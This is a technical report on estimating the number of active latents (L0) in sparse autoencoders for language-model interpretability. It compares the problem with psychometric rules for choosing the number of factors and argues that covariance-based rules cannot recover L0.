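# Estimating the right number of active latents when decomposing neural network activations

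## What is being counted: factors, dictionary size and active latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to approximate the vector of numbers a larger network computes at one layer. It takes that vector as input and outputs a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Whoever trains an SAE has to choose how many directions each sum may use. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, call this number L0. For several years, most of them treated it as a trade-off with no right answer, because raising L0 makes the approximation closer but the description longer. It is an open question whether the data also determine a correct value for L0.

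Choosing the number of active latents in an SAE resembles an older problem. A psychologist who gives a few hundred people a battery of tests has to decide how many underlying abilities to infer from the scores. Psychometrics and statistics have developed rules for this decision, such as parallel analysis, which compares the scores with random data of the same size. These rules don't carry over directly because the psychologist needs only one count, while an SAE involves several.

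### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and, at every layer, computes a vector for each token, called an activation. The activation has $d$ entries, where $d$ is often in the thousands. Each entry can be treated as the output of one neuron, but single entries are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

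The usual alternative is to look for directions instead of neurons. On this view, the network represents properties of its input, called features, each as a direction in activation space. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

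A feature is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They rejected "any function of the input" because it admits mixtures such as cat-plus-car, and "any property that humans understand" because a network may pick up a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed yet. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. A count of features can be no more precise than the definition it uses, so this imprecision affects the rest of this report.

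A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. In superposition, a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference stays low when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time.

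*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with colours to show why the number of active features matters. The features are red, green and blue, represented by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each colour is the sum of these arrows, scaled by the amount of each primary. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) then lands on exactly the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so the point alone can't identify the colour. Limiting each colour to at most two of the three primaries makes the stored values recoverable, because each point then corresponds to only one colour.

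Some researchers question whether a learned list of directions is needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a language model's MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer) are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs. This seriously challenges the need for a learned list for those neurons, but less so for the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output and on which many SAEs are trained, because the residual stream's coordinate axes have no special status.

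### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation $x$ that it takes in. The encoder computes the hidden units and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $a$ are the latents. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one direction per latent, form the dictionary, and the number of columns is the dictionary size. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. Early papers also called the latents "features". More recent work, such as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), uses "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for the property of the network that the latent may or may not capture.

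Training minimises a loss with two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(a),$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and $S$ penalises activity in the latents. Some variants drop the second term and build the limit into $\sigma$. The idea of writing a signal as a sum of a few items from an oversized dictionary is much older than SAEs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces it to neuroscience and signal processing. The older methods mostly run a search to find the best few items for each signal separately. An SAE's encoder predicts them in one pass, which is what makes the approach affordable on the activations of a large language model.

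The variants differ mainly in how they limit activity. The first SAEs for language models, from 2023, used an L1 penalty, in which $S(a)$ is the sum of the latents' sizes. This gives a usable gradient, but it penalizes strongly active latents more than weakly active ones, so training shrinks all of them and makes reconstruction worse. L0 can be set only indirectly, by choosing $\lambda$.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) removed the sparsity penalty. Its TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the others, so L0 is $k$ on every input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixed only the average L0. BatchTopK keeps the $b \times k$ largest latent values across a batch of $b$ inputs, so some inputs have more than $k$ active latents and others fewer. After training, a single threshold replaces the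 comparison across the batch.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty counts active latents instead of summing their sizes. The gradient of this count with respect to the thresholds is zero almost everywhere, so training uses an estimated gradient that comes only from values close to a threshold. As with L1, the user picks $\lambda$ and sees the resulting L0 only after training. Bussmann and colleagues tried penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, to get L0 values near 16, 32 and 64. Their dictionaries for that model had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, so under 3% were active on a typical input.

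### What depends on the choice

Someone who uses an SAE to interpret a model sees each token as a list of active latents, and L0 is the length of that list. A person or another language model writes a short label for each latent after looking at the texts that activate it. The same dictionary can be used to steer the model. The user adds a multiple of one latent's direction to the activation while the model runs, hoping to add one concept. Anthropic's best-known demonstration of steering made a chatbot bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

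Both uses rely on each latent's direction corresponding to one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a wrong L0 mixes several features into each latent. Steering with such a latent changes all of those features together, perhaps in a combination that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text. They suspect this partly explains why steering with SAEs has often given disappointing results.

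The disappointing results also have explanations unrelated to L0. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple methods: a classifier built on latents did not beat one built on the raw activations, and plain prompting steered a model better than an SAE did. They point out that a reconstruction holds less information than the original, and that prompting is hard to beat because developers train language models to follow instructions. They think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. If they are right, the choice of L0 matters more, because a researcher who does not know what to expect is unlikely to notice that a latent blends several concepts.

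### The factor model and the dictionary model

Factor analysis and sparse dictionary learning both write an observed vector as a matrix times a vector of hidden quantities:

$$\underbrace{x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon}_{\text{factor model}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{x = D c,\ \ \text{few nonzero entries in } c}_{\text{dictionary model}}$$

In the factor model, $x$ contains one person's scores on $d$ tests. Each column of $\Lambda$ records how strongly the tests depend on one factor, $f$ contains the person's standing on the factors, and $\varepsilon$ is noise particular to each test. There are fewer factors than tests. Everyone has some standing on every factor, such as verbal ability, whereas a sentence about fishing may not mention Canada at all. The number to find is therefore the number of columns of $\Lambda$, which is the same for the whole sample.

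The matrix $D$ in the dictionary model has a column for each feature, and it may have far more columns than rows. Almost all entries of the vector $c$ are zero, and which ones are nonzero depends on the input. (With real activations the equality holds only approximately, so one adds a noise term here as well.) The number of columns of $D$ and the number of nonzero entries of $c$ are separate counts, and neither determines the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that conventional factor analysis, principal component analysis and independent component analysis return at most as many directions as the data have dimensions. With superposition, $D$ has more columns than that, so these methods can't recover all of them.

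### Four numbers

The rank of the data is the number of dimensions the activations span, and it is at most $d$. The number of features is the number of columns of $D$. Two other counts are the number of features active on a particular input and the average of that number over all inputs.

Rank and L0 differ in a synthetic data set from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It has 50 mutually perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 11 active at a time, so the L0 is 11. Across many inputs, every feature appears and adds variation along its own direction, so the activations span 50 dimensions and the rank is 50. The L0 can't be inferred from the rank, because making the features rarer or more common would change the L0 but leave the rank at 50.

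In that example, the rank equals the number of features because there is no superposition. The two numbers differ in the pentagon example from Elhage and colleagues, shown in the last row below.

| Synthetic data | Dimensions | Rank | Features | Active on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs | 20 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 perpendicular features, some common and some rare | 100 | 50 | 50 | 11 |
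| 5 overlapping features, each active on 10% of inputs | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |

The number of active features varies between inputs. Suppose 50 features are each active independently with probability 0.22. An input then has 11 active features on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50 \times 0.22 \times 0.78} \approx 2.9$, so counts from 8 to 14 are ordinary. The range is wider if features tend to occur together. A TopK SAE with $k = 11$ would match the average but use the wrong number of latents on most inputs.

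Language model activations seem to vary much more than this. Bussmann and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE that used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A cluster at the low end came from the special token that opens a text, which carries little information. This variation is good evidence that inputs differ in how much there is to describe, but it does not show what the average should be, because the experimenters set the average themselves.

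Dictionary size is a setting that is easy to mistake for the number of features. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in 2023, and a year later Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 12 million latents were ever active. They also repeat a warning from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that having 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

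### What a true sparsity level would be

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define the true L0 as the average number of features active per input in the process that generated the data. In the notation of the dictionary model,

$$\text{true L0} = \mathbb{E}\,\|c\|_0 = \sum_i P(c_i \neq 0),$$

where $\|c\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries of $c$. For synthetic data this is known exactly, because whoever wrote the generating program chose the probabilities: five features at 0.4 each give 2.

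Nobody wrote such a program for a trained network. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), modelled activations as built from unknown "ground truth network features" and looked for a dictionary with a close match to each. This model is a hypothesis, and a true L0 exists only to the extent that something like it holds. The activations would have to be sums over a definite list of directions, with a real difference between a feature that is absent and one that is faintly present. The list would also have to contain the features the network represents, which may not be all the features in the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of toy networks, distinguishes the two because a network that is too narrow gives some features no direction. Such a feature may be present in the text but adds nothing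 to the activation, so it should not be counted.

We can't replace the hypothesis by defining the right L0 through quality of fit alone. Gao and colleagues explain why in a footnote. If an SAE has an unlimited dictionary and uses one latent per input, its directions can be packed so densely that some latent lies arbitrarily close to every activation, and the reconstruction is perfect. If the right L0 were the smallest number of latents that reconstructs the activations well, it would therefore be 1 for any network, and the dictionary would reveal nothing about how the activations are put together.

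## How psychometrics and statistics choose the number of factors

Most rules for choosing the number of factors use the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix. Suppose $n$ people take $p$ tests, and we rescale the scores on each test to have variance 1. The correlations between pairs of tests form a $p \times p$ matrix. Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the variance of the rescaled scores along one direction, and it is large when several tests rise and fall together along that direction. The eigenvalues add up to $p$ because each test contributes a variance of 1. A typical rule sets a cutoff and keeps as many factors as there are eigenvalues above it.

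Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, warn that keeping too few factors can blend one factor with another, while keeping too many adds minor factors based on one or two tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also expect blending in an SAE with the wrong L0.

### Kaiser's rule and the scree plot

In 1960 Henry Kaiser proposed keeping every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. If the tests had nothing in common, every eigenvalue computed from the whole population would equal 1, so a larger value indicates shared variance. A factor above the cutoff also accounts for more variance than any single test. Kaiser also argued that scores on a factor have positive reliability if and only if its eigenvalue is above 1.

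These arguments apply to populations, but researchers work with samples. Chance correlations in a sample push about half of the eigenvalues above 1 even when the tests are unrelated. When Braeken and van Assen simulated unrelated data, Kaiser's rule gave at least two factors in every data set with eight or more variables. The rule remains popular, partly because packages such as SPSS apply it by default.

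To use Raymond Cattell's 1966 scree test, a researcher plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and judges by eye where a steep drop turns into a nearly straight, gently sloping tail, like the rubble (scree) at the foot of a cliff. The researcher keeps the factors before this elbow, but many plots have several elbows or none. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* describes a simulation with 200 people and four true factors. The scree test usually gave four, but the answer varied a lot between data sets because the plots were ambiguous.

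### Parallel analysis and the Marchenko–Pastur edge

John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, replaces Kaiser's fixed cutoff with one that allows for chance:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Generate many data sets of the same size in which the variables are unrelated. Horn used random numbers. A later version shuffles each column of the real data separately, which keeps every variable's distribution and destroys the correlations.
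3. Record the largest eigenvalue of each random data set, the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all of the largest random ones. Compare the second eigenvalue with the second largest random ones, and continue until a comparison fails.

Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of its random counterparts, but most researchers now use the 95th percentile. In small samples, the results can differ a lot from those of Kaiser's rule. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) looks for a general ability behind AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough for Kaiser's rule to keep a second factor but below the 95th percentile for shuffled data, which was 1.92.

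Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967 how widely the eigenvalues of unrelated data spread. Let $\gamma = p/n$ be the number of variables per sample. As $n$ and $p$ grow with $\gamma$ fixed at 1 or less, the histogram of eigenvalues approaches the density

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda - a)(b - \lambda)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda}, \qquad a = (1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2, \quad b = (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2,$$

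and the largest eigenvalue approaches the upper edge $b$. A rough argument shows where $b$ comes from. Write the data as an $n \times p$ matrix of independent entries with variance 1. The most that such a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1 is close to $\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{p}$. The largest eigenvalue is the square of that stretch divided by $n$, so it is close to

$$\frac{(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{p})^2}{n} = \left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

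Parallel analysis estimates the same quantity by simulation. In large data sets, the largest random eigenvalue hardly varies between simulations, so its average, its 95th percentile and the edge $b$ converge on one number, and comparing the first real eigenvalue with simulated ones amounts to comparing it with $b$. The two cutoffs are already close in modest samples. For one data set with 20 variables and 200 people, Braeken and van Assen got a first cutoff of 1.71 from parallel analysis, and the formula for $b$ gives 1.73. For later eigenvalues, parallel analysis sets a cutoff slightly lower than $b$ because it compares the second real eigenvalue with the second simulated one, and so on, but the difference is small for the first few.

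Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, dropped the simulation and used the edge as the cutoff, with a more general formula for when the variables have unequal variances. Their method gives the same answer every time and ran 10 to 15 times faster than ordinary parallel analysis. They proved that, in the limit of large data and under some technical conditions, it keeps every factor clearly above the noise and none below it. Pure noise can still produce one spurious factor, because its largest eigenvalue falls just above the edge in some samples. To guard against this, they suggest keeping a factor only if it is at least 1.05 times as large as noise would make it.

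### Strong factors hide weak ones

Random data are a fair comparison only for the first factor. Since the eigenvalues must add up to $p$, a very strong first factor leaves less variance for the rest, but the cutoff stays the same. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing. It is common because students' test scores usually reflect a strong overall ability and the prices of many stocks move together.

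Correlated factors cause the same trouble. Braeken and van Assen give the population eigenvalues for $K$ factors that each affect $J$ tests, where every test has loading $a$ (its correlation with its factor) and every two factors have correlation $\rho$:

$$\lambda_1 = 1+(J-1)a^2+(K-1)J\rho a^2, \qquad \lambda_2=\dots=\lambda_K = 1+(J-1)a^2-J\rho a^2.$$

All remaining eigenvalues equal $1-a^2$. With four uncorrelated factors, five tests each and loadings of 0.564, the top four eigenvalues are all 2.27, above the cutoff of 1.73 for a sample of 200 people. If the factors have correlations of 0.6, the first eigenvalue rises to 5.14 and the next three fall to 1.32, below the cutoff. In a simulated sample from nearly this design, parallel analysis found one factor.

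Their remedy, the empirical Kaiser criterion, lowers the cutoff as factors accumulate. The $j$-th eigenvalue $\ell_j$ must exceed

$$\ell_j^{\text{EKC}} = \max\left(\frac{p-\sum_{i<j}\ell_i}{p-j+1}\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2,\ 1\right).$$

The fraction is the average variance left for each remaining eigenvalue. The fraction starts at 1, so the first cutoff is the Marchenko–Pastur edge, and it shrinks after every strong factor. The floor of 1 on the cutoff comes from Kaiser's reliability argument. This criterion found all four factors in the sample where parallel analysis found one.

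An invented example shows how much the rules' results can differ. Suppose 100 people take eight tests and the eigenvalues are 2.70, 1.30, 1.05, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.45. The edge is $(1+\sqrt{0.08})^2 = 1.65$.

| Eigenvalue | Kaiser cutoff | Marchenko–Pastur edge | Empirical Kaiser cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1.30 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
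| **Factors kept** | **3** | **1** | **2** |

The third empirical cutoff, for example, is $(8-2.70-1.30)/6 \times 1.65 = 1.10$. On a scree plot, the biggest drop comes after the first eigenvalue, but the straight tail begins at the fourth, so one reader would keep one factor and another would keep three.

Dobriban and Owen addressed shadowing with deflation, which subtracts each accepted factor from the data and recomputes the noise edge from what remains. In simulations with one moderate and one strong factor, the undeflated method stopped detecting the moderate factor once the other was about seven times as strong. The deflated version still detected it but sometimes added a spurious factor.

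Deflation failed when Dobriban and Owen applied it to real data on 9,730 genetic variants in 1,043 people from 51 populations. Ordinary parallel analysis kept 212 factors, and the deterministic version kept 122. With deflation, every subtraction lowered the cutoff enough to admit another factor, until the count reached 1,042, the maximum possible for the data. A stricter version, which accepts a factor only if its direction can be estimated accurately, stopped at 4. That is probably too few, since plots showed clusters of people along at least the first eight directions. The stricter version is still useful because, although such data may well contain hundreds of real genetic factors, a factor whose direction nobody can estimate helps little with interpretation.

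The comparison-data method, which John Ruscio and Brendan Roche published in 2012, deals with the problem by simulating data that do have factors. It fits a one-factor model to the real data, simulates many data sets from the model, and measures how far their eigenvalues are from the real ones. It repeats this with two factors, then three, and stops when another factor no longer brings the simulated eigenvalues closer to the real ones. Braeken and van Assen report that this improves considerably on parallel analysis when factors are correlated. They caution that it needs heavy computation and that no theory predicts when it will work.

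### Partial correlations and information criteria

Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial test looks at the correlations that remain after removing components. Velicer (1976), in *Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations*, introduced it because none of the existing solutions was fully satisfactory. For each number $m$ of components, the researcher removes the first $m$ from the data, computes the correlation $r_{ij}^{(m)}$ between what is left of tests $i$ and $j$, and averages the squares:

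$$\text{MAP}(m) = \frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(r_{ij}^{(m)}\right)^2.$$

The number of components to keep is the $m$ with the lowest average. For example, six tests might form two unrelated groups of three, with correlations of 0.7 within one group and 0.6 within the other. The average starts at 0.170, falls to 0.122 after the first component is removed and to 0.100 after the second, then rises to 0.250 after the third. The minimum correctly gives two components. The average rises after that because the shared variance is already gone, and removing another component makes the small residuals that remain more strongly correlated. The method needs no simulated data, but it tends to keep too few components when each one affects only a few variables.

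Information criteria treat the question as a choice between models. A model with more factors always fits at least as well, so the criterion charges for each extra parameter. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, give the general form

$$-2\ln L_k + c\,q_k,$$

where $L_k$ is the likelihood of the data under the best model with $k$ factors and $q_k$ is its number of free parameters. The lowest value wins. Akaike's criterion (AIC) sets $c = 2$, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets $c = \ln n$, which penalises extra factors more heavily once there are eight or more samples. Description-length methods rest on a similar trade-off between fit and complexity.

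Economists often have hundreds of variables as well as hundreds of observations, and Jushan Bai and Serena Ng designed a criterion for that setting in 2002. One version chooses the $k$ that minimises

$$\ln V(k) + k\,\frac{n+p}{np}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{np}{n+p}\right),$$

where $V(k)$ is the average squared error after fitting $k$ factors. Under their assumptions, the chance of choosing the correct number approaches 1 as $n$ and $p$ both grow. Eight variables are far too few. On the invented list above, the penalty is 0.27 per factor, every additional factor lowers $\ln V$ by more than that, and the criterion never stops adding factors.

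### The simulation record

Simulations can measure a rule's accuracy because the experimenter sets the true number of factors. *Factors Influencing Four Rules For Determining The Number Of Components To Retain* (1982) tested Kaiser's rule, the scree test, Velicer's test and Maurice Bartlett's significance test on ten samples from each of 48 population matrices. The scree test and Velicer's test performed best overall.

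William Zwick and Velicer added parallel analysis in their 1986 study, which became the standard reference. They again used 48 population matrices and drew five samples from each at two sample sizes, for a total of 480 samples. The matrices differed in the number of variables and components, in how strongly the components affected the variables, and in whether some variables depended on several components or on none. Zwick and Velicer found parallel analysis "consistently accurate". Dobriban and Owen note that in about 65% of its errors, it kept too many components.

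Later studies mostly agree. Eaton (1991), in *Determining the Number of Principal Components*, found that parallel analysis and Velicer's test were both extremely accurate, and that accuracy depended most on the strength of the components and the number of variables per component. *Impact of different conditions on accuracy of five rules* used 138,000 simulated data sets covering 690 combinations of conditions. Kaiser's rule was the least accurate, and Velicer's test did best with few people and many variables.

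Davey and Dai (2020), in *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms*, ran a comparably large test on binary data. They wanted to count the patterns behind missing answers in surveys, where each entry is either present or absent. They tested 1,000 data sets in each of 108 conditions, which combined 1, 3, 5 or 10 components, 3, 5 or 10 variables per component, three sample sizes and three rates of missing data. Parallel analysis gave the correct number of components in 87.8% of data sets, the empirical Kaiser criterion in 79.3% and Kaiser's rule in 73.3%. A method that calculates the position of the scree plot's elbow was correct in 67.4%.

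Sample size mattered most for parallel analysis. With 1,000 people, it found the right number of components at least 95% of the time in all 36 conditions, but with 100 people it did so in only 14. The empirical Kaiser criterion also did well in most of the large samples, but it never found the right number with 1,000 people and ten components of ten variables each. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on the design. Davey and Dai's components were only moderately correlated, whereas the criterion has an advantage when scales are short and highly correlated.

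Exploratory graph analysis is a newer alternative that draws a network in which variables are points and partial correlations are links, then counts the clusters to estimate the number of factors. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* recommends preferring it for continuous data in all circumstances, based on simulations. In *Dimensionality assessment in ordinal data*, Markos and Tsigilis (2024) simulated answers on ordered rating scales and found that it beat parallel analysis, particularly in complex designs. These results weaken the case that parallel analysis is the best rule, but they don't support a return to Kaiser's rule.

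Nearly all of these studies simulate data with a few strong factors and otherwise only noise. High scores therefore show that a rule can recover the number of factors when a definite number exists. They are much weaker evidence of how well the rule works when the strength of the factors falls off gradually.

### Real data and very large samples

In one software engineering example, methods for choosing the number of factors disagreed widely. Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, measured about 1,000 classes (units of code) from Apache Maven, a tool for building Java programs. They used 21 measures of properties such as the size of a class and how much other code depends on it. Parallel analysis kept 21 factors, one per measure, so it gave no reduction. Kaiser's rule gave 5, the scree plot was consistent with anything from 2 to 7, and theory suggested 6. The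 researchers started with seven factors and moved to six because one of the seven was based on only two measures.

Three of the same researchers, Arif, Kuutila and Ralph (2026), repeated the exercise with 54 measures and 1,279 classes in *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics*. Parallel analysis suggested 22 factors, which they rejected as clearly unreasonable. They started from eight instead and settled on six, which were easier to name and closer to the theory. In survey research, *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) presents a questionnaire on whether people feel that an AI system shares their values. Its developers chose two factors because the eigenvalues dropped from 7.58 for the second to 2.57 for the third.

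| Data | Kaiser | Parallel analysis | Scree plot | Researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 code measures (Ralph and colleagues) | 5 | 21 | 2–7 | 6 |
| 54 code measures (Arif and colleagues) | 8 | 22 | 2 or 8 | 6 |
| Questionnaire (*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Ralph and colleagues attribute the 21 factors to the size of the data set. This is a weakness of parallel analysis, because the Marchenko–Pastur edge approaches 1 as $n$ grows and any shared variance, however slight, eventually passes. If the invented list of eight eigenvalues came from 1,000 people instead of 100, the edge would fall from 1.65 to 1.19 and two factors would pass. With 100,000 people, the edge would be 1.02 and three would pass. The eigenvalues are the same each time, and only the confidence that they are not due to chance changes. Researchers who study language models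 always have large samples, since they can collect as many activations as they can store.

The printed output for the code measures suggests another cause. The program used a version of the correlation matrix that leaves out the variance specific to each measure, and such a matrix can have negative eigenvalues. The last eigenvalue from the real data was −0.18 and its counterpart from random data was −0.20, so the program counted it as a factor. Eight of the 21 factors have negative eigenvalues and can't correspond to any shared variance. Sample size better explains the factors in the middle of the list. The eighth factor, for instance, passed with an eigenvalue of 0.27 against 0.07 for random data, although 0.27 is little more than 1% of the total variance of 21 measures.

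The figure of 5 for Kaiser's rule is no more reliable. It came from a different calculation, and the parallel-analysis output lists six eigenvalues above 1. Both sets of eigenvalues include negative values, which a full correlation matrix never has, so Kaiser's justification doesn't strictly apply to either.

### Whether a true number exists

Many methodologists think the search for the correct number of factors is misguided, and Preacher and colleagues collect their arguments. Cattell held that the real number of factors is much larger than the number of variables, and Lloyd Humphreys thought it was probably infinite. Robert MacCallum and others point out that relations between factors and test items are rarely linear and that loadings differ from person to person, so every factor model is false to some degree. Others think a true, finite number exists but finite samples can never reveal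 it. Some researchers consider the true number unimportant as long as the factors describe the data well or predict new data.

In an influential 1969 model of this situation, Ledyard Tucker, Raymond Koopman and Robert Linn simulated tests with three sources of variance: a few major factors, very many minor ones, and a part unique to each test. In a battery of ability tests, verbal ability might be a major factor. Minor factors might include familiarity with a subject that comes up in three questions, or a turn of phrase that two questions share. Minor factors cause real correlations, so a sensitive enough rule will find them. On this account, parallel analysis is working correctly when it keeps more factors in larger samples, because it tests whether a factor is distinguishable from noise. But researchers usually want to know whether the factor is important.

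Preacher and colleagues tested several criteria on data of this kind. Their simulated tests had 9, 12 or 15 variables and between one and five major factors, which accounted for 60% of the variance, plus many minor ones. AIC chose the number of major factors well with 100 people but kept far too many with 500 or more. BIC stayed accurate in larger samples than AIC did but eventually overcounted too, especially at 3,000 people when there were few major factors. The most reliable rule accepted the smallest number of factors for which the model's misfit might plausibly be below a fixed tolerance. Such a rule ignores minor factors in samples of any size, because the tolerance doesn't shrink as the data grow. However, the number of factors it selects depends on the tolerance, which someone has to choose.

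They then asked which number of factors best predicted a fresh sample from the same population. With 100 people, the best number was usually the number of major factors. With more people it rose, sometimes substantially, because the minor factors could be estimated well enough to improve prediction. Predictive accuracy therefore can't define a single correct number of factors for a population, since the best number depends on the sample size.

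The idea of a right number of factors still has some merit. Preacher and colleagues call a number $m$ approximately true if a model with $m$ factors fits reasonably well, one with $m-1$ fits substantially worse, and one with $m+1$ fits hardly any better. Not all data have such a number, so it is worth checking for one in each case. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package that estimates a questionnaire's factors from language-model embeddings of its wording, includes a variant of the comparison-data method for this check. It plots the misfit for each number of factors, and the plot shows whether a sharp boundary separates major factors from minor ones.

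A true L0 needs a similar boundary on each token, between the features that are present and those that are absent.

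## Why eigenvalue rules cannot count active features

Suppose a researcher collects a million activations from one layer of a language model, computes their covariance matrix and runs parallel analysis on it to estimate L0. One reason this fails is that a covariance matrix in $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, but a network in superposition stores more than $d$ features.

The ceiling alone would barely affect an estimate of L0, which is usually far below $d$. The more basic problem is that an eigenvalue count estimates how many features exist in the data, not how many are active at once, even without superposition. For Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50 perpendicular features, a perfect rule would return 50, although the L0 is 11.

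Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, avoid the limit of $d$ features by training an SAE first. They compute each latent's share $q_i$ of the total activity and define the effective number of features as $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i)$, which can exceed $d$. This is still a count over the whole data set, so three features with equal shares give 3 whether each is active on 1% of inputs or on half of them.

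The sizes of the eigenvalues alone cannot determine L0. A rare feature adds less variance than a common one of the same strength, but it can add just as much if it is stronger.

### Two data sets with one covariance matrix

Let feature $i$ have the unit direction $v_i$ and a coefficient $c_i$ that equals $m$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. (Here $p$ is a probability, no longer a number of tests.) The variance of the coefficient is

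$$\mathbb{E}[c_i^2] - \mathbb{E}[c_i]^2 = pm^2 - p^2m^2 = p(1-p)m^2.$$

If the features are independent, the activation $x = \sum_i c_i v_i$ has no cross terms in its covariance, which is

$$\text{Cov}(x) = p(1-p)m^2 \sum_i v_i v_i^\top.$$

A feature's probability of being active, $p$, and its strength, $m$, affect the activation covariance only through the product $p(1-p)m^2$. A rare, strong feature and a common, weak one can therefore contribute the same amount to the covariance.

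The three arrows from the colour example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, make this concrete:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The sum of the matrices $v_i v_i^\top$ has diagonal entries $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac32$ and $0 + \tfrac34 + \tfrac34 = \tfrac32$, and the off-diagonal terms cancel, so the covariance is $1.5\,p(1-p)m^2$ times the identity matrix. A data set with $p = 0.1$ and $m = 5/3$ and another with $p = 0.5$ and $m = 1$ both have $p(1-p)m^2 = 0.25$, so both have a covariance of 0.375 times the identity. Both also have zero mean, because the three vectors $v_i$ add up to zero. But the L0, which is $3p$, is 0.3 in the first data set and 1.5 in the second.

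No rule that uses only means and covariances can distinguish these data sets. This includes the eigenvalue rules, Velicer's partial correlations, and the information criteria for factor models with normally distributed scores, which all start from the covariance matrix. Parallel analysis would nearly always keep no factors in either data set, because it cannot distinguish two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance from noise.

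Setting $m = 1/(2\sqrt{p(1-p)})$ gives the same covariance as these two data sets for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the L0 could be anything between 0 and 3. In any dictionary of independent features, with or without superposition, adjusting a feature's strength can offset a change in its probability of being active and keep the covariance the same. The triangle differs only in that the means also stay equal.

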